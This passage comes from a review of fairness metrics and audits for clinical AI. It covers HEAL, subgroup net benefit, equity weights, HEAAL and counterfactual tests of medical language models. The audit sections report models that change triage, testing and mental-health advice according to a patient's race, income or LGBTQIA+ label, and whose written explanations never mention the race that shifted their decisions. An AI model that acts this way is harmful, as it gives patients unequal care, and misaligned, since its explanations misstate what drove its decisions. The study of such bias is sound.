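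Schaekermann and Horn therefore want developers to use the metric together with a Pareto condition, which rules out any change that would give a group worse outcomes or worse model performance than it has now. A hospital that already uses Model 2 could not switch to Model 1, because accuracy for group B would fall from 80 to 70 percent.

This condition works less well when the hospital's present tool is worse than both models. If that tool is right 65 percent of the time for both groups, both models satisfy the condition, and a hospital that went by the HEAL score would still pick Model 1. To avoid this, the hospital would have to compare the models with each other as well as with the present tool. The condition can also be too strict, since it would rule out a change that raised accuracy for group A from 60 to 80 percent if accuracy for group B fell from 90 to 89 percent.

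Matos and colleagues recommend caution with a version of HEAL based on true positive rates. They regard it as a form of reparation, which society might want, but think using outside health data could seem arbitrary. Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that HEAL cannot show how much a model would reduce disparities, because that depends on what happens to patients before and after they use the model.

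### Subgroup net benefit

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, try to estimate a model's effect on patients. Subgroup net benefit (sNB) measures how a group fares once a model is in use, counting the group's illness, the cases helped and the false alarms.

The formula builds on scores for individual patients. An untreated patient scores 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. An ill patient who is treated scores λ (lambda), which is 1 if the treatment is fully effective and 0 if it is useless. Treating a healthy patient lowers their score by some amount *h*, because of side effects, worry or wasted time.

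Few doctors could put a number on *h*, but many can name the risk *t* above which treating a patient is worthwhile. At that risk, treating and not treating are equally good, because a chance *t* of gaining λ balances a chance 1 − *t* of losing *h*. So *t*λ = (1 − *t*)*h*, which gives *h* = λ × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Before anyone is treated, a group's average score is the share of its members who are healthy, or 1 − prevalence. Each true positive (TP) then adds λ to the group's total and each false positive (FP) takes away *h*. For a group of *N* patients, the average becomes:

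sNB = 1 − prevalence + (λ/*N*) × [TP − (*t*/(1 − *t*)) × FP]

The second half of the formula, without λ, is ordinary net benefit, which medical statisticians use to compare models. They leave out prevalence because it is the same for every model tested on the same patients, but it differs between groups. If nobody gets treatment, ordinary net benefit is zero for every group, even though the sicker group is worse off.

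In the two groups of 1,000 patients, 30 and 10 percent are ill, and a model catches 80 percent of the ill patients in each. If treatment is half as good as never having been ill, λ is 0.5. If treatment is worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 20 percent, *t* is 0.2, and a false alarm cancels a quarter of the benefit of a correct flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| sNB if nobody is treated | 0.70 | 0.90 |
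| True positives | 240 | 80 |
| False positives | 160 | about 53 |
| Gain from the model | 0.10 | about 0.03 |
| sNB with the model | 0.80 | about 0.93 |

The gap between the groups falls from 0.20 to about 0.13, even though the model fails equalized odds. Group A gains more because it has more ill patients to help. An auditor who looked only at the false positive rates, 22.9 percent versus 5.9 percent, might conclude that the model is unfair to group A.

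But a smaller gap is weak evidence that a model serves the sicker group well. Suppose the model caught only 150 of the 300 ill patients in group A, with 100 false alarms. Group A's score would be about 0.76, and the gap would still fall, to 0.17. Yet the model would miss half of group A's ill patients and only a fifth of group B's. When one group has three times as much illness, even a mediocre model will often narrow the gap.

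As with error rates, the difference between groups can shrink without the ratio shrinking. If 1 − sNB is the burden that remains, the model reduced each group's burden by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20 in group A and from 0.10 to 0.067 in group B. Group A's burden is therefore still three times group B's.

### Diabetes and lung cancer in the UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on records from the UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers. Their first model predicted which of 477,558 people would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer them to a programme of diet and exercise. They set *t* at 15 percent, and they set λ at 0.58 because a trial had found that such a programme reduced the risk of diabetes by 58 percent.

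They expressed the results per 10,000 people, so a score of 10,000 would mean that diabetes placed no burden on the group:

| | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95 percent confidence interval 32 to 66), which is real progress but leaves almost nine-tenths of the original gap of 421. When the researchers left ethnicity out, the model underestimated the risk for Asian people, who gained 32 fewer points per 10,000 (16 to 49). Paulus and Kent expected this harm from omitting race in such decisions.

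For comparison, the researchers calculated the effect of referring a random 5 percent of people. This also narrowed the gap, by 25 per 10,000, but only because it harmed Asian people less than white people. An auditor who reported only the change in the gap would have recorded random referral as a success. Audits should always report each group's scores alongside the gap, because those scores show the harm.

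All these gains are calculated, since nobody in the study joined a programme because of the model. The researchers also assumed that the programme would work equally well for every ethnic group. The formula allows a different λ for each group, but an auditor would need separate evidence of how well the treatment works in each group, and trials often include too few minority patients to provide it.

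Comparing a model with referring nobody suits a new programme, but it would be misleading for the triage model, because nurses were already finding most of the urgent patients. Suppose that the nurses missed 20 in each district and raised as many false alarms as the model does. With λ at 0.5 and *t* at 0.2, the gap between the districts is 1,000 per 10,000 with no triage, 475 with the nurses and 525 with the model. The model therefore narrows the gap compared with no triage but widens it compared with the nurses. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose comparing groups before and after a model's introduction, which would require the hospital to calculate the nurses' score first.

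Their other model chose people for lung cancer scans. They set *t* at 1.5 percent and λ at 0.20, an estimate of how far screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. The model flagged 4.8 percent of people. The score of the most deprived fifth rose from 9,933 to 9,938, and that of the least deprived fifth from 9,975 to 9,976. With no limit on scans, the health service could scan everyone whose risk was high enough, so helping the most deprived did not conflict with helping everyone.

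When the researchers limited scans to 3 percent of people, the overall score and the score of the most deprived fifth came into conflict. The health service could raise the cut-off to the same level for everyone, or keep it lower for the most deprived fifth and raise it further for the rest. The researchers identified the *Pareto frontier*, the set of choices where improving either score would lower the other. Across this frontier, the overall score changed by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the score of the most deprived fifth changed by 4.2. With a limit of 1 percent, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8.

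Helping the most deprived fifth therefore causes only a small overall loss, but that figure is an average that includes their gain, so the other four-fifths must lose about 2 per 10,000 on average. Some of them would have had a scan under the other policy and will find their cancer later. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues leave the choice between the policies to decision makers, and point out that a health service could also pay for more scans.

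### Following the whole decision

Net benefit represents the several steps patients go through after a prediction with two numbers, λ and *t*. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) modelled these steps separately for UTICalc, a tool that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the risk is above 2 percent, UTICalc recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. If the risk is above 5 percent once the urine results are in, it recommends antibiotics.

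The first version of UTICalc used race as a predictor. A later version replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever, and the gap in true positive rates between Black and other children narrowed significantly. Anderson and colleagues then drew a decision tree showing each possible path, such as one in which a child has a catheter, gets antibiotics and turns out to have a resistant infection. They assigned each outcome a value based on its cost to the insurer or family.

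Dropping race changed the catheter recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, and for 27 of them the new recommendation was to use one. The average expected value was almost the same, 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after. The gap between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, a change the researchers report as not statistically significant. They conclude that making predictions fairer does not necessarily make outcomes fairer.

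That conclusion is right in principle, but this evidence for it is unreliable. The gap more than halved, and the reported p-value of 0.44 is hard to reconcile with the small standard deviation reported for the change. The values also come from bills, which poorly reflect how much a catheter distresses a one-year-old. An auditor who models the decision more fully has more chances to make a questionable assumption.

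### Equity weights

A committee choosing between the two ends of the lung screening frontier has to decide how much extra weight to give a gain for the most deprived fifth. If that group gains 4.2 per 10,000 and each of the other four groups loses about 2, the committee should favour the most deprived only if it weights their gain about twice as heavily as the others' losses.

Health economists call such a number an *equity weight*. They use it in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how a treatment's benefits and costs fall on different social groups. Analysts can stop there or also weight each group's gains by how poor its lifetime health is, as Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026) explain in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*. This weighting is one way to quantify priority to the worse off.

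A common method, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, uses a single parameter, ε (epsilon), for how much people dislike inequality. The weight for the poorest group relative to the richest is:

weight = (lifetime health of the richest group / lifetime health of the poorest group)^ε

The parameter ε sets how much extra weight a health gain gets when it goes to people with worse expected health. If ε is 0, everyone's gains count equally. In England, a child born in the most deprived fifth of areas can expect 66.37 quality-adjusted years of life, compared with 77.63 for a child born in the least deprived fifth. A survey put the English public's ε at nearly 11. With ε at 10, a gain for the child in the most deprived fifth counts (77.63/66.37)^10, or 4.79, times as much as the same gain for the child in the least deprived fifth.

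This weight is very sensitive to the measure of health. When Skarda and colleagues repeated the calculation with years in self-reported good health, which came to 51.43 and 69.96, the weight rose to 21.69. This measure treats any year in less than good health as worth nothing, which makes the gap look larger, and raising the ratio to the tenth power magnifies the difference. A committee could more than quadruple the priority it gives to deprived patients by choosing a different official health statistic.

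It is equally sensitive to ε. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* (2026) reports that the United States has no established value for ε and that earlier work suggests a range from 0.5 to 3. With the English figures for lifetime health, an ε of 3 gives a weight of only 1.6.

The choice of ε could change the decision about lung screening. If the other four-fifths share the loss equally, a gain for the most deprived fifth counts about 2.8 times as much as an average gain for the rest when ε is 10, so the committee should favour the most deprived. When ε is 3, the gain counts about 1.4 times as much, which is too little to justify favouring them.

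Surveying the public may be a fair way to choose a value. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) asked Americans to choose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always gave the richest fifth seven more years of healthy life and the poorest fifth three. Programme B always gave the richest fifth three more years, but its benefit to the poorest fifth fell from eight years in the first question to two in the last.

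The median respondent preferred B as long as it gave the poorest at least four years, so this person would give up four years for the richest to gain one for the poorest. This trade-off implies an ε of 9.1 and a weight between six and seven, far above the range in the earlier literature.

The median weight of six or seven is a poor summary of these answers, though, because few respondents held that middle position. Only 440 of the 965 respondents gave answers consistent enough to analyse. Of those, 132 chose A every time, even when B would have given the poorest five more years and the population more years in total. Another 154 chose B every time, including in the last question, where both groups would have been better off with A. So 35 percent of the 440 chose leveling down. Some may have meant it, but others may have given the same answer all seven times without considering the questions.

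Analysts have little experience with these methods. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*, found only 28 eligible studies up to August 2025. A full analysis needs detailed data on each group, and *Aggregate distributional cost-effectiveness analysis* (2025) recommends a simpler version for places that lack such data.

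The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to fund, announced in 2025 that it would start using distributional analysis. It will measure effects on inequality but not apply equity weights. This resembles the two-stage view and seems wise, given how much the weights vary. A committee can still use the weights to check its reasoning, for example by testing whether its decision would be the same at any weight between 1.5 and 5.

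### HEAAL, a procedure for hospitals

Unlike the HEAL metric, HEAAL (Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle) is a procedure that hospitals can follow to check whether an AI tool might worsen inequity. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, developed it with clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and a community representative, and drew on a workshop with 77 people from ten US health care organisations and four partner organisations. The procedure has 37 steps for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, across eight decisions from identifying the problem to updating or retiring the tool.

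The hospital first identifies existing inequities from published research, its own records, and people who know the patients' experience. It then sets an equity objective, which may range from keeping a gap as it is to reducing it significantly. It chooses a fairness metric only after setting the objective, and it must write down why the metric suits that objective. Once the tool is in use, staff monitor the gap and change or withdraw the tool if the hospital is not moving toward its objective.

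In the triage example, this order would require the hospital to look up the nurses' past miss rates before anyone tested the model. It would also leave the moral choice to the hospital's leaders, who could decide that not widening the gap is enough.

Kim and colleagues assess an algorithm's fairness separately from its effect on health equity, because the two can differ. They cite a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. A clinic might use it to double-book a slot when a patient is unlikely to come. Researchers who assessed this plan found it would worsen inequity, because patients at high risk of missing appointments would have to share a slot when everyone turns up.

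A model can look unfair when judged against old records and still help patients. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with kidney disease, but doctors have diagnosed all 100 in the first group and only 60 in the second. A model that flags 80 of the 100 in each group will seem to raise more false alarms in the second group, because many of the people it flags there have no diagnosis. If the hospital then tests those people, they finally get treatment.

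The same records would distort subgroup net benefit. The second group's score without treatment would be 0.94 instead of 0.90, so the group that doctors had neglected would appear healthier than the other. HEAL has a similar weakness if its health data come from diagnoses. Deaths are harder to miss than kidney disease, which is a reason to prefer death data even though they leave out a lot. HEAAL at least requires staff to ask patients and clinicians what the records might be missing.

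Kim and colleagues concede that hospitals could not apply the full procedure to every tool without significant support. A hospital cannot rely on another's assessment, because the same tool may reduce a gap in one place and widen it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also worry that hospitals will use the procedure as a "rubber stamp", for example by selecting the patients or results that make a tool look harmless. They suggest a public registry, like those for clinical trials, where hospitals would state their plans in advance. So far only one team, at Duke, has reported testing HEAAL in full. It tested a model for predicting sepsis in children that Duke had built itself, whereas most hospitals buy their tools.

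### What the measures need, and why language models are harder

| Measure | Information it needs | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| HEAL metric | Each group's health for the relevant conditions, and the model's performance in each group | Which groups and which measure of health to use |
| Subgroup net benefit | Prevalence, true and false positives, and the effect of treatment in each group | The risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile |
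| Equity weights | Each group's lifetime health, and how much it gains or loses | How much to dislike inequality |
| HEAAL | Local records, the views of staff and patients, and results after launch | The equity objective |

This information is easiest to supply for a model that predicts one disease and leads to one treatment. A medical language model that answers patients' messages may deal with chest pain, a rash and a lost prescription. A single HEAL score for a chatbot that covers all of medicine would mean very little, because HEAL requires a ranking of groups by their health for the conditions in question, and the ranking for heart disease may differ from the one for depression. In the skin study, the result for age went from 0.0 to 73.8 percent when the researchers looked at cancer alone.

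Calculating subgroup net benefit requires counts of true and false positives, which a paragraph of advice does not supply. An auditor can get some of these counts by turning part of the text into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply told a patient with possible heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance. Doctors would have to agree on which patients needed an ambulance, and on how many needless ambulances are acceptable for each heart attack the model catches. But the auditor would then ignore everything else in the reply, so two replies that told patients to call an ambulance would score the same even if one did so in plain words and the other at the end of five paragraphs of medical terms.

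The effect of treatment is even harder to estimate, because advice helps only if people follow it. Suppose treatment is half as good as never having been ill, as before, but fewer people in group A have transport or paid sick leave. As a result, 50 percent of group A can act on the advice, compared with 80 percent of group B. λ is then 0.25 for group A and 0.40 for group B. With the same true and false positives, the gap falls from 0.20 to about 0.18 instead of 0.13. An auditor would have to follow up with patients to learn what they did, because the model's text would not show it.

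Even that may not be enough for software that drafts notes or summaries. If a summary leaves out that a patient lives alone, the harm depends on whether a doctor notices, what the doctor decides, and what happens to the patient weeks later. No trial provides a λ for such an omission. Kim and colleagues have not yet validated HEAAL for generative AI, but a hospital could still use HEAAL's first steps to identify a gap and set an objective. It could then measure a narrower outcome before and after launching the software, such as how often patients who need an interpreter return to the emergency department within a week.

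## Controlled tests of medical language models

Several large audits have used counterfactual tests on medical language models and found that the models' recommendations change with the patient's identity. The models often recommend more care for patients from disadvantaged groups, which makes it harder to say what is wrong.

### The same emergency with a different patient

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on 500 short emergency cases in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an early version of their study. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the cases, each with the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and vital signs, and two physicians checked 200 of them. The researchers then made 24 versions of each case. One had no social details, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black,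 transgender, unhoused or high-income. The models answered four multiple-choice questions about every version: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

The final study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reports that the study covered 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. They were more likely to recommend urgent care, an invasive procedure or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises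 the study, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups at six to seven times the usual rate.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. In the early version, labels such as Black, unhoused or transgender raised the share of "urgent" answers by less than two percentage points across the nine models, and only two models showed a significant difference on triage. But GPT-4o was 73 percent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as unhoused. Such an assessment might help a depressed patient, but it might also lead a doctor to attribute abdominal pain to anxiety.

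Stating a patient's sex or insurance status does not always lead a model to recommend more care. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often, but its answers indicated that women needed less pain medication.

### Judging whole answers

Medical chatbots usually give users several paragraphs of advice, which is harder to score than answers to multiple-choice questions. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of such advice in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. They assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions with 4,619 examples in total, many written to provoke a biased answer. Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 answered them, and physicians, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings.

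Raters looked for six kinds of bias:

- information that is wrong for some groups
- answers that leave out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- failure to mention social causes of a health gap
- failure to correct a prejudiced question
- advice that could deprive some groups of information or care

The equity experts found bias in 12.6 percent of the answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0 percent of the answers to ordinary health questions that people search for online.

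This already goes beyond a purely technical audit. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that people in a certain group tend to be diagnosed with cancer late, but does not mention their poor access to screening. The answer contains no statistical error, yet under the fourth item a rater should mark it as biased. Someone who wants audits to stay technical would have to drop that item.

The ratings also support the concern about comparability. On one set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8 percent of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0 percent. Members of the public reported it more often than either group. Two hospitals that hired different kinds of raters could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same chatbot. Even expert raters could miss a mistake. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white patients have skin of different thickness, only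 one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it.

EquityMedQA includes pairs of questions that differ only in the person's identity or circumstances. Raters first had to decide whether the ideal answers to both questions were the same. For example, an answer about a fever should mention malaria if the person is in Lagos, but probably need not if the person is in Oslo and has not travelled. Equity experts were more likely than physicians to think the ideal answers differed. A counterfactual test treats any difference between the answers as suspect, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences are medically appropriate, and qualified people disagree about that.

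Equal error rates can hide differences in the kinds of errors models make. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* found similar proportions of inaccurate answers whether or not the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. The models tended to misstate clinical guidelines when the prompt didn't mention one, but when it did, they tended to reason illogically, miss the need to intervene or overlook guidelines written for LGBTQIA+ patients.

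### Fair but useless

A model that tells every patient to go to the emergency department treats all groups alike. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) found models that came close to doing this. They used real hospital records to build two yes-or-no tasks, one on whether a patient needed immediate emergency care and one on whether a patient should receive opioid painkillers. Each case had one version without demographic details and 12 that each paired one of four racial groups with male, female or intersex. With three levels of clinical detail, this came to more than 50,000 prompts.

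mFARM combines five measures. They cover differences between groups in the average prediction, in how far a label moves it, in how much it varies, in the overall spread of predictions, and in whether the label matters more when the model is confident. Adappanavar and colleagues explain the need for several measures with clinically identical patients from two groups. A model gives the four patients in one group a probability between 0.68 and 0.72 of needing emergency care, and gives the four in the other 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, but nobody in the second group can rely on the prediction.

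One study tested four small open models. On the emergency task, BioLlama scored 0.847 out of 1 for fairness but was right only 49.2 percent of the time. Half the correct answers were "yes", so random guessing would have been about as accurate. Further training on similar cases raised its accuracy to 73.8 percent and its fairness score to 0.883. All four models became more accurate with this training, but two became somewhat less fair on the emergency task.

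The models also relied more on demographic labels when they had less medical information. When the prompt contained only the patient's age and main complaint, BioLlama's fairness score on the emergency task fell from 0.847 to 0.331, and that of another model, Qwen, fell from 0.690 to zero. This matters for health disparities because people who rarely see a doctor tend to have short records. An auditor who tests a model only on detailed notes may miss the problem in the patients most exposed to it.

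mFARM's score falls as the differences between groups grow, whichever group benefits. A model that gave Black patients lower priority than white patients could get the same score as one that gave them higher priority. The number alone would not tell a hospital which of the two it had bought.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to identical text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a model that made six decisions per case, including whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid. They compared the decisions in every pair of runs of the same case, and the model's decision differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7 percent. Across six models, the rate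 ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

A counterfactual audit that reports only how often answers changed may therefore be reporting mostly noise. Suppose a model recommends intensive care with probability *p* for one version of a case and *q* for the other. The two answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

chance of a change = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

The same quantity can be written as

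½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

Half the part in square brackets is the noise, which is how often the model would give different answers to the same version, averaged over the two versions. The label adds only the square of its effect. If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 60 percent, noise alone produces a change 49 percent of the time and the label raises this to 50 percent, so a ten-point difference in access to intensive care would barely show in the result.

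In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six of 24 decisions. That result alone might have misled them, because repeating the case with the description unchanged altered five. They later discovered that they had worded one prompt differently in the reference runs, so they draw no conclusion from either number.

They recommend that auditors run each version several times, report the noise separately for each kind of decision, and test the model at the settings the hospital will use. Turning off random sampling removed the disagreement between runs in three of four models they ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached through an online service. Above all, auditors should check the direction of the changes. If a label has no effect, changes should favour each version about equally often, so a strong lean to one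 side is evidence of an effect even when the overall rate of change is no higher than the noise.

### Five models and four kinds of team

Some developers now build teams of language models that discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the models will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. They added one word to each of 120 real emergency cases, so that "a 47-year-old male" became, for example, "a 47-year-old Black male". None of the five open models they used was among the strongest available in late 2026, but hospitals can run such models on their own servers.

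Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first rated the patient separately on the five-level triage scale, where 1 is the most urgent. They then revised their ratings over two rounds after receiving answers from other copies, and a final call to the model made the team's decision. In one kind of team, every copy received all the others' answers. In the other three, each copy received answers only from its two neighbours in a ring, received only the answer of the copy before it in a chain, or communicated through a central copy.

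The models already responded to race before any discussion. For each model, Wang and colleagues compared 1,440 pairs of initial ratings:

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The percentages prove little by themselves, since the main model Bellibatlu and colleagues tested changed its decisions about as often on identical text. The direction of the differences is much better evidence, because 462 of the 574 favoured the Black version, and noise alone would have produced a roughly even split. The pairs are not independent, since each case supplied 12 per model, but chance is unlikely to explain why all five models leaned the same way.

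Discussion did not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues ran each of the 20 combinations of model and team three times, for a total of 60 runs. The Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 runs, and there was no gap in the other three. The average gap for each combination ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. If every change is one level, a net two to seven of every 100 patients are rated more urgent when described as "Black".

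One patient was a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the white version of the case at level 3. Three rated the Black version at level 2, and the other two switched to level 2 after reading those answers. A reviewer who read the record for either version alone would have seen a unanimous, defensible decision, and could have found the difference only by comparing the two records.

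An audit of accuracy would also have missed the racial disparity in the teams' decisions. On 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the teams' average error for the Black and white versions never differed by more than 0.044 levels, while the single models were wrong by an average of 0.71 to 1.04 levels. The models' explanations did not reveal the disparity either. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models give reasons, the teams reached different decisions on the two versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

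Neither asking for fairness at the last step nor deleting race from the text used at that step changed the gap much, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Warning every copy about its own possible bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. The gap shrank by 67 to 94 percent when each copy read a different version of the patient description and was given all the others' answers. A simpler remedy was to remove race from the text before any copy read it. This made the gap zero by definition, and accuracy stayed about the same.

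### Bias or redress?

This shift counts as bias in a counterfactual test because two patients with the same symptoms get different ratings. Someone who wants to reduce disparities might call it redress. If emergency staff tend to underrate the urgency of Black patients' cases, a model that rates them slightly more urgent counteracts that tendency.

There is evidence that staff underrate these patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits, in which about a third of the most urgent cases received the wrong triage level. Black men were 41 percent more likely to be undertriaged than a white comparison group. This large difference makes the redress reading worth taking seriously.

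But the shift is small by comparison. Suppose nurses undertriage 30 of every 100 white patients who need urgent care. If the risk for Black men were 41 percent higher, nurses would undertriage about 42 of every 100. Even the largest gap between versions, about seven patients in 100, would offset little more than half of that difference, and only if the nurses would have undertriaged all seven. The smallest gap would offset a sixth.

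Whether the shift could help depends on how the undertriage happens. If a nurse records a Black patient's symptoms correctly but rates him too low, a model that does its own rating from the note would not repeat the mistake, and extra urgency for Black patients would overshoot. If the nurse instead records his pain as milder than it is, the note understates his need, and a model that treated notes about Black patients as somewhat too reassuring could be more accurate for them. The case for redress is strongest here, but such a model would still fail a counterfactual test for bias, because the test holds the note fixed and so treats the note as equally accurate for both patients.

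The experiment offers little evidence that the models are making a correction of this kind. They also rated the Hispanic version more urgent than the white one in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version in 18, which looks more like a general reaction to any minority label than a response to a known pattern of undertriage. The models that Omar and colleagues tested recommended fewer tests for low-income patients, which a system that gave priority to the worse off would be unlikely to do. The very high rates of mental health referral for LGBTQIA+ patients suggest stereotyping. The two studies tested different models, so the faults may have different causes, but no single policy of redress would produce all of these results.

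The accuracy results give the redress reading a little support. All five models rated patients less urgent than the hospital had in more than a third of the 60 cases, so moving the Black version up tends to bring it slightly closer to the recorded level. The same would be true of the white version, so the sensible remedy for a model that undertriages everybody is to raise both. The recorded levels, which come from the MIMIC database, are also a doubtful standard. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cautions that they are nurses' first assessments and prone to mistakes. If the nurses underrated the urgency of Black patients' conditions, matching their ratings would not prove that a model supports good care.

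More urgent care can also do harm, because moving one patient up the queue delays another, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disparity is not a benefit in either direction, because care should depend on what patients need, not who they are. This goes slightly too far, since a patient with an early infection who moves from level 3 to level 2 may benefit a great deal. But they are right that their results don't show more appropriate care for either group.

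The shift also fails morally as a form of redress. Nobody decided on it, nobody can say why it happens, and its size depends on which model the hospital bought and how the developer arranged the copies. Patients could challenge a weight that a committee had published, but they would not know about this shift. The extra urgency also depends only on the patient's race, so a homeless white man with no regular doctor would get none of it.

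On present evidence, a hospital should treat the shift as a fault and remove it, but better evidence could change that. An auditor could take the records of real Black patients who needed intensive care within hours of arriving, and run each record through the model with and without the patient's race. If including race helped the model identify many more of these patients, with few extra false alarms, removing the shift would do harm. The hospital would then have to weigh that harm against its reasons for not using race, and look for a way to get the same benefit from better notes. Auditors need this kind of data to test the redress reading, and they can't get it by swapping labels.

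### What changing the label leaves out

A patient's background is seldom as explicit in real clinical notes as it is in these test cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model may ignore an explicit label and still respond to a name, a postcode or a clinician's style of writing. Passing the test therefore shows only that a model does not respond to the explicit label.

How patients write, and in what language, may also affect the advice models give. KevinMD's *AI bias in health care reads the writer not the symptom* (2026) describes an experiment in which informal or hesitant messages made models 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage at home. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages and measured how often each expressed uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. All 13 did worst in the group containing Swahili, Hausa,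 Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 91 percent in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali to 84 percent in these four, and Phi-4-mini's fell from 91 to 25 percent. A model that ignores every ethnic label could therefore still give confident wrong advice more often to Somali speakers than to Russian speakers.

A counterfactual test does not measure accuracy, so an auditor might also judge each decision against published clinical rules. Bellibatlu and colleagues plan to do this, but they warn that those rules come from the same health system whose disparities they want to study. If the rules allow too little pain relief, a model that gives every patient too little will look both correct and fair.

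A model's ordinary mistakes may affect existing health gaps more than its reaction to labels does. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 real cases at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two matched the physician's triage level in 61.7 percent of cases. When a model underrates urgent patients, a poorer district suffers more because it has more of them, even if the model ignores every label.

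## Observations of algorithms, hospitals and development teams in practice

To learn how algorithms affect patients, researchers have to study them in use. The best-known example is a risk score that US hospitals used to decide which patients got extra help.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their later medical records. The hospital automatically put forward everyone in the top 3 percent of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

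The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration on cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the gap, such as trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the reason, a score that predicted cost accurately would understate how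 ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top 3 percent from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which a hospital could not know in advance.

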